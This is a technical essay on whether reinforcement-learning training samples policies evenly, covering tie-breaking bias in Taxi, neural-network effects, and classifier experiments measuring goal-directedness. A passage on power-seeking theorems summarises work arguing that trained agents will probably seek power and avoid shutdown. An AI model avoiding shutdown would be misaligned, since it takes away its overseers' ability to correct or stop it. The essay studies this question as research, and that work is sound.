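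After the first round, the entries are αa, αb, αc and αd, so the greedy policy compares a with c and b with d. The rewards are independent draws from U[−1, 1], so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and learned URS gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4, as UPS does. The ideal for γ = 0.9 gives stay/stay a probability of only 0.029.

Updating some entries more often than others doesn't change the result. If the agent has updated the entry for staying in A three times and the one for switching only once, the greedy policy compares roughly 3a with c. Each is still equally likely to be larger, because both are symmetric around zero.

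In the second round, the value of the next state begins to count. The entry for staying in A now exceeds the one for switching by

α × [(2 − α)(a − c) + αγ(max(a, c) − max(b, d))].

Dividing the bracket by 2 − α turns this into a one-step lookahead comparison with a discount rate of αγ/(2 − α). For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that rate is only 0.0045. While αn is small, where n is the number of rounds, the effective discount rate is about γα(n − 1)/2. It reaches 0.04 after ten rounds, and at that rate the closed formula for the ideal gives stay/stay a probability of 0.243. Learned URS therefore starts close to UPS and moves slowly towards the ideal.

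Under one reward function, staying gives a reward of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, and switching gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent in A gets a discounted return of 4 by staying forever and 7.2 by switching to B and staying there, so switch/stay is optimal. But staying in A has the higher Q-value at first, because its reward is immediate. With a step size of 0.01, the greedy policy changes from stay/stay to switch/stay in round 185. With a step size of 0.1, it changes in round 19.

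If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, stay/stay earns 79 per cent of the optimum, stay/switch earns half of it and switch/switch earns nothing. An even draw from the policies that earn at least 75 per cent of the optimum would return stay/stay and switch/stay equally often, but Q-learning stopped before round 185 returns stay/stay every time.

Sparse rewards lead to a different bias. Suppose only one of the four transitions, chosen at random, has a nonzero reward, which is positive or negative with equal probability. Ties go to the first action, "stay". After one round, only one entry in the Q-table is nonzero, so at most one of the two rows can have "switch" as its greedy action, and the policy switch/switch can't occur.

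| Policy | Ideal URS | Learned URS, one round | Ideal, one reward | Learned, one reward, one round | Learned, one reward, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| stay/switch | 0.340 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| switch/stay | 0.340 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| switch/switch | 0.292 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |

One round of training makes stay/stay 8.6 times too common with dense rewards and 4 times too common with a single (sparse) reward. Because these factors differ, they don't cancel in the sparse-to-dense ratio. That ratio should be 4.3 for stay/stay, but it is 2 in the learned samples. For switch/switch, it should be 1.3 but is 0.

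With enough training, learned URS matches the ideal because there are no ties. With a single reward, half of the draws are penalties, and each penalty leaves a tie in the other state that training can't break. Q-learning always resolves this tie in favour of "stay", the first action. This happens to make all four policies equally common, so their ratios to UPS are all 1, instead of the correct 0.5 for stay/stay and 1.5 for switch/switch. If "switch" were the first action, those two ratios would be 0 and 2, and the ratio of sparse to dense for stay/stay would be 0 instead of 8.6.

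Replacing the zeros with tiny random rewards removes the default actions but doesn't make the comparison accurate. After one round, the tiny rewards determine the action in the row that lacks the main reward, so each policy has probability 1/4, as under learned URS. A classifier would find no difference between the two samples, although the ideal distributions differ.

Every policy is optimal when the only reward is a penalty on a transition that the policy never uses. So if a single transition has a reward, drawn from U[−1, 1], and policies are drawn evenly from the optimal set, the penalties alone give every policy a ratio of at least 1/2, whatever the number of states and actions. Xu, Ngo and Soto write that many policies will have a ratio of 0 in the single-reward case, because most policies aren't optimal for any very sparse reward function, but this is true only of positive rewards.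 A fixed tie-breaking rule removes the guarantee of 1/2, because it gives the penalties' whole share to a few policies and can leave the others with none of it.

### Default actions in Taxi

Taxi has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 cab positions, five passenger locations (one of them inside the cab) and four destinations. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the agent can reach only 400 of them during an episode. In the other 100, the passenger is already at the destination, which normally means that the episode has ended. The agent sees four of these immediately after a successful drop-off, so 404 states are reachable and 96 never occur.

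A Q-table still has a row for each of the 500 states, and a policy taken from it assigns an action to each one. If the table starts at zero, ties go to the first action, and training begins from the usual start states, then the rows for the 96 states that training never reaches stay at zero. The greedy policy therefore chooses action 0, "move south", in all 96 states, regardless of the reward function or the length of the training run.

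UPS picks each of the six actions with equal probability in these rows, so the probability that it picks south in all 96 is 6^−96, or about 2 × 10^−75. A classifier that receives the whole policy could therefore separate learned URS from UPS almost perfectly without using any state that the agent can reach. Three of the rows would be enough for 99.8 per cent accuracy, because UPS picks south in all three only once in 216 draws. The agent sees the four end states but never acts in them, so their rows also stay at zero and add to the effect.

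Such a classifier would not recognise a policy drawn from the ideal distribution. If the rewards cover all 500 states, exact URS also chooses the best action in the 96 states, which will almost never be south in all of them. Learned URS never produces such a policy, so the policy's learned ratio is 0, even though it is optimal for its reward function.

Whether any of this happened in the published experiments depends on how the code set the table's starting values and broke ties. Xu and Rivera describe their step size, discount rate and exploration schedule, but neither of these. If their program filled the table with small independent random numbers, each action would be equally likely to have the largest entry in an untouched row. Those rows would then have the same distribution as under UPS, so they couldn't be used to tell where the policy came from. Breaking ties at random would have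 the same effect.

One of their results is at least compatible with default actions. Their classifiers rated Taxi tables as strongly URS after ten episodes of training on the game's normal reward. Ten episodes of up to 200 steps each make at most 2,000 updates, fewer than the 2,400 entries in the 400 rows where the agent can act. Many entries must still have had their starting values, and many whole rows probably did too.

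When both samples come from Q-learning, the 96 rows contain the same default actions in both, so a classifier can't use them to distinguish learned USS from learned URS. This doesn't fully cancel the bias. If the ideal distributions differ in those states, the learned samples have lost that difference. Rows that the agent can reach but seldom visits also remain a problem. The reward influences which rows these are, so a classifier could distinguish sparse from dense training by where the default actions remain.

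## What neural networks add to the bias

In Taxi, training never changes 96 rows of the Q-table. A neural network has no such rows, because it calculates every state's Q-values from a description of the state using the same parameters. Training in one state therefore also changes the values of others, including states the agent never visits. The greedy actions in unvisited states then depend on the network's architecture, its initial parameters and the states it was trained on. Randomising the tie-breaking rule no longer helps, because these values are rarely tied.

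The update rule shows where this comes from. With θ for the network's parameters, Q-learning changes them by

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] ∇Q(s, a).

The bracketed term is the same as in the tabular rule. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) measures how much each parameter affects Q(s, a). In a table, every entry is its own parameter, so the gradient is 1 for the entry being updated and 0 for all others. In a network, a step that raises Q(s, a) also shifts every other value that depends on the same parameters.

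The best-known method of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games. Standard DQN stores past transitions and trains on small random batches of them. It calculates max Q(s′, a′) with a target network, a copy of the main network that it updates only occasionally.

### Policies that the network can't express

A function with few parameters can't represent every policy, as a table can. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) considers an extreme case with two actions and a single parameter, Q(s, a) = θψ(s, a), where ψ is fixed. If θ is positive, the greedy policy takes the action with the higher ψ in every state, and if θ is negative, it takes the other one. In the corridor, only two of the eight policies are then possible, whatever the reward.

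The paper also shows that exploration can determine whether training settles. In all three cases it distinguishes, the average update is stable if the agent favours actions with high current estimates. If the agent ignores the estimates and chooses at random, the update is stable in only one. With a table instead of a network, the only requirement on exploration is that the agent keep trying every action in every state.

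An inexpressible policy can also mislead training about the policies that remain. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call this delusional bias. In their example, an agent starts in state 1 of a chain of four. "Continue" moves it to the next state, and in state 4 it ends the episode with a reward of 2. "Stop" ends the episode without a reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and moves the agent to state 4 with probability 0.1. There is no discounting. Two parameters determine all the Q-values:

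| State | Q for stop | Q for continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

Continuing everywhere earns 2, but no parameters produce that policy, because the greedy policy continues in state 2 only if θ₁ is positive and in state 3 only if θ₁ is negative. The best policy the function can express stops in state 1 and continues in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The parameters θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 produce this policy.

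Q-learning moves away from these parameters. Under them, continuing in state 3 has a value of 2, so an update for continuing in state 2 has a target of 2. The current estimate there is −1.6, so the update raises θ₁. But raising θ₁ lowers the value of continuing in state 3, which set the high target. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.5, training converges to a compromise of about θ₁ = −0.235 and θ₂ = 0.279. The agent now also stops in state 4, because 0.279 exceeds 0.235, and earns only 0.3. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the better policy if it skips the updates that rely on incompatible choices.

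Leaving exact ties aside, the function can express only six of the 16 policies, so learned URS gives the other ten zero probability. Training also doesn't reliably pick the best of the six.

Lu and colleagues point out that every function of limited capacity has some set of choices that it can't combine. In small environments this limit may never matter. A network with a separate input for each of Taxi's 500 states can represent any policy, just as a table can. Delusional bias is a greater concern where states far outnumber parameters, which is also where experimenters need networks. Training on complete observed returns instead of bootstrapping, which builds each target from the network's own estimates, doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) finds that related failures can still occur,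 and traces them to the alternation between estimating values and acting greedily on them.

### Loss of rank during training

A network may lose the ability to express some policies as it trains. Its last hidden layer turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, called features, and the Q-value is a weighted sum of them. If the features of different states become too similar, the network can no longer give those states independent values. Researchers track this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features span.

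Recent evidence suggests that rank collapse is less harmful than researchers once thought. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 612 training runs on simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the rank collapsed and more than three quarters of the units in the measured layer became inactive, yet the agent kept improving and no run diverged. Fast early growth of the Q-values predicted divergence much better than inactive units, which did no better than chance. The evidence on rank is more mixed, because a fall in rank after learning had begun predicted divergence about as well as growing Q-values did. Bu and colleagues also used very wide networks without the usual stabilising layers, and algorithms for continuous actions instead of DQN.

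In DQN, the rank doesn't always fall. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the rank rose from about 107 to 119, out of a possible 128, over about 40 million steps on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout.

These results qualify an influential finding by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the effective rank of the feature matrix as the smallest number of its singular values that add up to at least 99 per cent of the total. The singular values measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. Singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, for instance, give an effective rank of 3. When DQN trained on a fixed set of recorded Atari games, the effective rank often ended between 20 and 100, although the network had 512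 features. When DQN collected new experience as it trained, the rank fell further the more updates the network made per step.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. Restarting the network from fresh parameters in every round didn't prevent the collapse. Training it on complete observed returns prevented it, as did training it directly on the correct Q\*-values in a small grid. They concluded that bootstrapping was the main cause. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later found that bootstrapping alone couldn't explain the collapse, and that other factors could distort the apparent link between rank and performance.

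These studies are mainly about performance, but a sampler depends on which policies remain available. Suppose an environment has ten states and two actions, which gives 1,024 policies, and the features are fixed and have rank k. Changing the weights on these features can then produce at most

2 × [C(9, 0) + C(9, 1) + … + C(9, k − 1)]

greedy policies, leaving ties aside. That is 1,024 for rank 10, 512 for rank 5 and 92 for rank 3. In real training the features also change and depend on the reward, so different runs may have different sets of 92 policies available. The effective rank also ignores weak directions, and these can still decide between two actions of nearly equal value. A low rank therefore needn't make learned URS 11 times as concentrated, but it makes an even draw from the optimal set less plausible.

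### Greedy actions that change with every update

Updating a network on one batch also changes its outputs for states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn and describes how churn in the values and churn in the policy feed into each other and bias later updates.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how fast the policy changes by comparing the network with a copy one update older and counting the states in which the greedy action differed. In a variant of DQN on Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states. Over ten million updates, that comes to roughly a million changes per state. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in a tenth of all states, and the median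 answer was 1,000.

The changes continue after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, where its play was arguably optimal, about 5 per cent of greedy actions still changed with each update. Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Moving data or targets:** churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the training data, and also when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns.
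- **Interchangeable actions:** most changes weren't between actions with the same effect, and making extra redundant actions available hardly affected the rate.
- **Small differences in value:** a method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially.
- **Depth:** churn dropped dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

They conclude that churn probably requires both a non-linear function whose updates affect all states and a noisy learning process. In Catch, a small game they could also solve exactly, function approximation was the factor most closely associated with churn.

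Churn makes the sampled policy depend on the exact update at which training stops. If each greedy action in a ten-state MDP had a 10 per cent chance of changing at each update, independently of the others, two successive versions of the network would have the same policy only 35 per cent of the time. The Atari rate may not carry over to such a small environment. The tiny rewards that Xu and Rivera used to break ties in Taxi would have little influence on a network, because a difference of around 10^−9 is far smaller than the errors that cause churn.

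Churn may move the network from one optimal policy to another until training stops, but this wouldn't necessarily make the sample more even, because the network could spend more time at some of these policies than at others. Schaul and colleagues suggest that much of the churn leaves performance unchanged, since many policies have the same value. They also expect churn to favour actions that are nearly optimal according to the current estimates, so a network may stop at a near-optimal policy outside Π\*(R).

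### Does training sample from a prior?

If training doesn't choose evenly among solutions, it may still choose according to a rule that we can calculate. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested one such rule for image and text classifiers. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of training a network in small steps on random batches. They compared two probabilities for each function f that classifies every training example correctly:

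- **Random sampling:** draw parameters at random and keep only the networks that make no training errors. The probability of f is its share of these networks.
- **Training:** start from random parameters and train until there are no errors. The probability of f is the share of runs that end with it.

The first probability is a Bayesian posterior, equal to the prior probability of f (how often an untrained random network computes f) divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. If it agrees with the second probability, the preference for some solutions was already present in the architecture and the initial distribution of parameters, and training adds little to it.

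In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its answers on 100 further images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, functions. They estimated the training probabilities from up to a million runs. For random sampling, they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches very wide random networks.

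The same few dozen functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The probabilities that the two methods gave each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, with several architectures and variants of SGD. They could compare only functions common enough to appear in the samples, so their view that the pattern extends to rare functions is a conjecture.

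A factor of ten is small when probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it could change a coherence ratio from 1 to 10. Theory doesn't guarantee a closer match either. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size ends up moving randomly around an optimum, and with suitable settings this movement approximates Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives a similar link by assuming that the noise in the updates is constant over time and equally strong in all directions.

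Suppose Q-learning did follow such a rule. Let P₀(π) be the probability that π is the greedy policy of a freshly initialised network, and P₀(Π\*(R)) the total for all optimal policies. Learned URS would then be

P(π | learned URS) = average over R of 1{π ∈ Π\*(R)} × P₀(π) / P₀(Π\*(R)).

The ideal replaces the last fraction with 1/|Π\*(R)|, so the prior matters only when several policies are optimal, just as tabular tie-breaking does. When the corridor's only reward is a penalty in E, ←←← and →←← are both optimal. If an untrained network produced ←←← three times as often as →←←, the trained samples would contain them in a 3 to 1 ratio, whereas the ideal would produce them equally often.

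The results for classifiers may not carry over to Q-learning. A classifier trains on fixed labels, while Q-learning builds its targets from its own changing estimates. This made a difference in Kumar and colleagues' grid experiment, where the network kept a much higher rank when it trained on fixed correct values. A Q-learning agent's choices also determine which states it trains on. Finally, Q-learning has no natural stopping point like the one a classifier reaches when it makes no training errors. A Q-network's policy can keep changing after its performance has levelled off, whereas Schaul and colleagues found no large churn in preliminary tests on a digit classifier.

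### Theories that do without optimal policies

Turner and colleagues' earlier theorems on power-seeking assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with retargetability, which means that changing a procedure's inputs, usually the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

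Let f(A | R) be the probability that the procedure, given R, brings about an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement of the rewards makes B more likely than A whenever f(A | R) exceeds f(B | R). If n different rearrangements do this and never lead to the same reward function, then among all the rearrangements of any R, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

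The Pac-Man example has three possible outcomes: the ghost kills him, he eats an apple or he eats a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and fruit in four, so a maximiser survives twice as often as it dies. The same argument covers any procedure that responds to the swap in the right way, even if it isn't optimal. This excludes a procedure that always chooses death but includes one that picks an outcome at random, because random choice favours survival whatever the utilities are, so retargetability in this sense doesn't show that a system pursues a goal.

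What a trained agent learns to do depends heavily on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where most of the treasure lies outside the first room. A planner that could reach any screen would leave the room under most reward functions on the final screen, because far more screens lie outside. But DQN explores too poorly to get out under any reward based on collected items, so changing the items' values can't redirect it. Learned URS would then give zero probability to policies that exact URS favours. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values is enough to make it leave.

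Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require the procedure to sample evenly from the optimal set, only to respond appropriately when rewards are swapped. It still counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, which suits rewards drawn independently from one distribution. But the result compares sets of outcomes, so it can't give the probability of an individual policy. It also doesn't prove that a particular network is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, but they acknowledge that this is speculation.

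They also warn that a trained agent may not pursue the reward it trained on. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address this by defining a set of training-compatible goals, those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assuming that the agent has learned one of them. For example, if an agent in the corridor never entered E during training, goals that differ only in the value of E are all compatible. They argue that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice.

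This approach requires a distribution over the compatible goals, though the training reward need not be the agent's goal. Treating all compatible goals as equally likely is an assumption about how networks generalise. The classifier experiments are a reason to doubt it, since the networks were much more likely to learn functions from a tiny fraction of those that fit their training data.

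## Experiments with trained policies: Taxi, CartPole and a language model

In 2024 the researchers who had proposed the coherence ratio began to apply it to trained policies. They ran two studies in Taxi, tried CartPole (a pole-balancing task), and then compared fine-tuned versions of a language model. Xu and Rivera presented the later results as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The researchers had no exact sample for comparison in any of these experiments, so a classifier that can separate two trained samples may be detecting a difference between the goals or only between the training runs.

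### Two Taxi studies

The first study, from April 2024, compared UUS, which rewards only terminal states, with URS. The researchers trained 50 Q-tables on reward functions of each kind and used the resulting 100 greedy policies to train classifiers. They then tried the successful classifiers on other kinds of policies, including some from ordinary Taxi agents trained on the game's normal reward (20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step). In October, Xu and Rivera reported a similar study that replaced UUS with USS, which gives substantial rewards to five of the 500 states.

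| | April 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | UUS against URS | USS against URS |
| Training policies | 50 of each | 50 of each |
| Episodes per policy | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Classifiers | fully connected and graph networks | ensemble of 40 graph networks |
| Test loss | below 0.2 for the successful ones | below 0.2 in one place, below 0.6 in another |
| Ordinary Taxi agents | like UUS up to about 10,000 episodes, then less so | like URS after any non-trivial amount of training |
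| Agents with 70 to 80 actions scrambled | lower rating | same rating |

The two studies' seemingly contradictory ratings of ordinary Taxi agents can both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. The normal Taxi reward resembles UUS because the only large gain comes from ending the episode, whereas USS mostly rewards states in which the agent can remain. Xu and Rivera suggest that this difference explains their result, since a Taxi agent can deliver its passenger only once, but an agent with a random sparse reward can return to a good state and collect the reward again. An ordinary Taxi agent could therefore be closer to UUS than to URS, and closer to URS than to USS. The disagreement about scrambled policies is harder to explain.

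The studies also drew opposite conclusions about how much computation the method needs. In April the ratings began to fall once the Taxi agents had trained for more than 10,000 episodes. The researchers concluded that classifiers trained on 1,000-episode policies eventually fail on agents with much more training, and they worried that rating a model might require about as much computation as training it. Xu and Rivera found ratings near zero, which means URS, at all training lengths. Their median Taxi agent had trained for about 200 episodes in one test and about 20,000 in another. They took the consistently low ratings as a sign that briefly trained samples, which need little computation, are enough. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that puts every Taxi agent in the same class for some superficial reason would produce the same result.

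The ratings also depended on how sparse USS was. When Xu and Rivera rewarded a tenth of the states instead of a hundredth, the ratings of all their test policies moved significantly towards USS.

In Taxi, the passenger's destination never changes during an episode, so the 400 states in which the agent can act fall into four separate groups of 100. With five rewarded states, each equally likely to be positive or negative, a given group has no positive main reward about 59 per cent of the time. The agent then has nothing to pursue except the tiny rewards that Xu and Rivera added to break ties. UUS has a similar problem, because each group has only one end state and its reward is negative half of the time. When it is negative, the agent only has to avoid finishing. A large part of each sparse policy may therefore reflect what Q-learning produces when there is no goal.

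### What the test losses mean

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average over test policies of the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that always gives a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of 0.2 means that the correct label typically got a probability of 0.82, which corresponds to a coherence ratio of about 4.5. At a loss of 0.6, the typical probability is 0.55 and the ratio is 1.2, which is only slightly better than always giving one half.

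Xu and Rivera report that a graph network could reach a test loss below 0.2 with enough training, but their list of settings says they admitted a classifier to the ensemble if its test loss was below 0.6. The ensemble behind the ratings may therefore include classifiers only slightly better than chance. One result depended on the choice of classifiers. An ensemble with an average loss of 0.5 rated policies from tree search lower than the Q-tables they were based on, while the main ensemble rated the two about equally.

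Xu and Rivera held back roughly a fifth of the 100 policies, so each classifier was tested on only about 20. We can bound the probability that a classifier that has learned nothing would get a low loss by luck. If each label is an independent coin flip, the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label is one half on average, whatever its outputs are. Over 20 policies, the product of these probabilities averages 2^−20. An average loss of 0.2 or less requires the product to be at least e^−4, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most e^4/2^20, or about 1 in 19,000. For a loss of 0.6 or less, the same bound is e^12/2^20, or about 16 per cent.

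A loss below 0.2 therefore shows a real difference between the two samples, even after allowing for repeated attempts (in April, only about one in eight runs of the graph network converged). A loss just below 0.6 could be luck, particularly if the experimenter trains many classifiers and keeps those that pass. Choosing classifiers by their test loss also makes that loss understate their loss on new policies.

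The error bars in the October study come from differences among 30 to 40 classifiers. They don't show how much the ratings would change with another 100 training policies, which is the larger uncertainty in a sample this small. Using more policies would have been practical, since the full set of Taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop.

Xu and Rivera also tried logistic regression on the list of actions, but it overfitted, which is unsurprising with about 80 training policies of 500 actions each. With more inputs than examples, a weighted sum can usually reproduce any labelling of the examples, including a random one.

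### Precautions against traces of training

The researchers had found trained URS policies very easy to distinguish from UPS policies, and they were concerned that a classifier might pick up quirks of the training process. Their main precaution was to train both samples, so they compared UUS or USS with URS. This removes traces that all the Q-tables share, but not biases that differ between sparse and dense rewards.

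The April researchers also trained both kinds of policy for the same number of episodes. This didn't ensure equal learning, because the entries in a UUS table don't reflect the reward until the agent has reached an end state. If a delivery takes 13 steps and the agent repeats the same route each time, the reward doesn't affect the value of the first move until the thirteenth delivery. With 1,000 episodes and 300 possible start states, the agent begins in each start state only about three times. A classifier can therefore separate the samples by how much of the table reflects the reward. The researchers later suggested that matching the policies by how well they performed on their own reward functions, relative to what was achievable, would have been better.

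The researchers also hid the Q-values from the classifier, giving it only the greedy action for each state. The Q-values were much smaller in the sparsely rewarded tables, so a classifier could have inferred the label from their size. Using only greedy actions removes the scale, but in rows with little information the actions still reflect starting values and uneven visits.

Xu and Rivera also added policies from Monte Carlo tree search to half of the USS and URS datasets. This method simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move, so its policies should show less of Q-learning's influence. But the search needs a rollout policy to play out its simulations. Xu and Rivera used trained Q-tables for this in the test cases, and if they did the same in the training data, the resulting policies share some of the Q-tables' tendencies. Adding such policies to both classes also increases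 the variety within each class but doesn't remove a difference between sparse and dense training.

Including searched policies in the training data also makes a good rating for other searched policies less informative. Tree search was one of the test cases because researchers often cite it as an example of what a goal-directed system might do internally. The searched policies received about the same rating as ordinary Taxi agents but with less confidence, which Xu and Rivera thought might be a failure of generalisation.

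### Wentworth's consistency test

The scrambled policies were supposed to fail John Wentworth's test, which came up earlier with the two-state environment. Wentworth set it out in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), starting from a program that stores intermediate results. In a stored Fibonacci sequence, each number should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, something is wrong, and we can see this without looking at the rest. An agent that cares only about the final state has a similar check. The value it assigns to a state must equal the highest value it can reach in one step:

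V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1).

The maximum is over the states s′ reachable from s, and t counts the steps. The agent's goal determines only the values at the last step. The condition on all earlier steps is the same for every goal, so we can test for consistency without knowing the goal.

Most policies don't come with a list of values, so the test is whether any suitable list exists. In Wentworth's example, a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, even though it could keep what it has each time. The carrot must then be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. This assumes the system would choose at random between equally good options. If it can break ties in any way, the three items can have equal values, so the test has to exclude lists in which everything is worth the same.

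A follow-up, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, shows that the policies that fail are exactly those whose choices contradict each other in a chain linking all final states. One example is a policy that always stays where it is when every state can be reached from every other. At some point it passes up each state in favour of every other, so all states must be equally good and the policy has no state to aim for. The theorem extends to approximately optimal policies, but its proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also requires that no rewards arrive before the final state.

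Richard Ngo, who mentored the project, initially pointed out that some value function always fits a given policy. After Wentworth replied that this holds only if every step may have its own reward, Ngo suggested a way to turn the test into a graded measure. He drew a boundary around a part of the environment with no rewards, so that only the exits matter. UUS uses the same arrangement, with terminal states as the exits. We can then check three things:

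1. When the policy heads for an exit, does it take the shortest path?
2. For each pair of exits, is there a fixed number k such that the policy prefers one exit unless the other is at least k steps closer?
3. Do these preferences put all exits in a consistent order?

k follows from discounting. If γ is 0.9 and two exits are worth 1 and 0.5, the better exit is the right choice when it is at most six steps further away, because 0.9^6 is above one half and 0.9^7 is below it. A policy that uses different exits from different starting points isn't necessarily incoherent, since the exits may be almost equally good. Counting the violations would give a measure that tolerates a few mistakes.

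In Taxi, the destination is fixed, so the agent can reach only one end state from any starting point and there are no pairs of exits to compare. This leaves only the measure's check for the shortest path, which measures how efficiently the agent delivers its passenger.

Xu and Rivera questioned whether Wentworth's definition suited their purpose. They trained a table on the normal Taxi reward and measured, every 400 episodes, the average of

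|Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)|.

If the table satisfied Wentworth's equation and γ were close to 1, this difference would be near zero, but it grew during training. They concluded that an equation without immediate rewards is a very strong assumption. The difference was almost bound to grow, though, because for a fully trained table it is exactly the size of the immediate reward. In Taxi that averages about 3.9 over the entries for states where the agent can act, mostly because of the penalties for illegal pick-ups and drop-offs. If the table starts with zeros, the difference starts at zero and has to rise towards 3.9. The experiment therefore measures the game's rewards and provides no evidence about whether the agent is coherent.

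### Why the classifiers noticed staying in place

To create incoherent policies, the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in trained Taxi policies so that the agent got stuck in loops. This lowered the ratings in April, as they had hoped, but in October the ratings stayed about the same, which Xu and Rivera count as a failed test.

By the exact definition, many of these policies should have had the lowest possible score. Every Taxi state in which the agent can act has an action that leaves the state unchanged. If a policy cycles through two or more such states, the agent could earn more by staying in the one with the highest reward. Exact URS with rewards on states therefore gives any such policy zero probability.

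Xu and Rivera then also swapped actions in the scrambled Taxi policies: south with north, east with west, and pick up with drop off. This reverses every move, so a policy that had been heading toward a place now heads away from it. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera inferred that the classifiers weren't measuring anything like Wentworth's coherence, and were probably responding to how often a policy stays in the same state.

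They argue that the swap preserves this feature because most pick-ups and drop-offs have no effect. The argument holds for those two actions but not for movement, since an agent that stays in place by driving south into a wall will drive away from the wall after the swap. But the swap also turns some moves into collisions, so the total may not change much.

In Taxi, how often a policy stays in the same state is a strong signal of how it was sampled. Of the 100 combinations of a cell and a direction, 32 run into a wall or the edge of the grid, and pick-ups and drop-offs do nothing in most states. As a result, 1,284 of the 2,400 state-action pairs, or 54 per cent, leave the state unchanged, and a UPS policy stays in place in about 214 of the 400 states. A policy that is optimal for random rewards on states does so only in the few states whose reward is close to the best within reach. This explains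 why URS and UPS are so easy to distinguish, so the ease of the task doesn't prove that the classifiers rely on training bias. Self-loops were also the best predictor in the exactly solved MDPs, where training could play no role.

In another test that supports the same conclusion, Xu and Rivera took Taxi policies and, wherever the agent stayed in place, half of the time replaced the action with a move to another state. They expected this to make the policies less coherent, because an agent with rewards on states should stay in a good state once it reaches one, but the classifiers rated the altered policies as even more strongly URS than the originals. A count of self-loops predicts this result when the alternative is UPS.

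However, the test was informative only for barely trained agents. On the normal Taxi reward, staying in place loses a point and achieves nothing, so an optimal agent never does it. After 20,000 episodes, as long as the agents in the comparison of USS with URS had trained, an agent should have few such actions left to replace, except in states it never visits. At that point, the altered policies received about the same rating as the originals, as we would expect if the alteration had barely changed them.

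The design of the graph network may have contributed to this. In each layer of such a network, every state combines its own information with that of its neighbours. Xu and Rivera's network had two layers, so if its graph links states that are one move apart, each state receives information from at most two moves away. That is enough to identify an action that leads nowhere, but not to follow a ten-step route or detect a long loop. Scrambling also changes only about 15 per cent of the actions, which has little effect on an average over all states but a much greater effect on the agent. If the changes are spread at random, about seven in eight 13-step journeys run into at least one of them.

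The same feature could explain the conflicting ratings of Taxi agents. Under UUS the agent gains nothing by waiting, whereas a URS agent waits in good states, so an agent that never waits looks more like UUS. In October the sparse agents could also wait and collect rewards. If they did so more often than the URS agents, an agent that never waits would look more like URS. Checking this would require counting self-loops in all the samples. Xu and Rivera call their account of the Taxi results incomplete and the tests inconclusive.

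### States that never repeat

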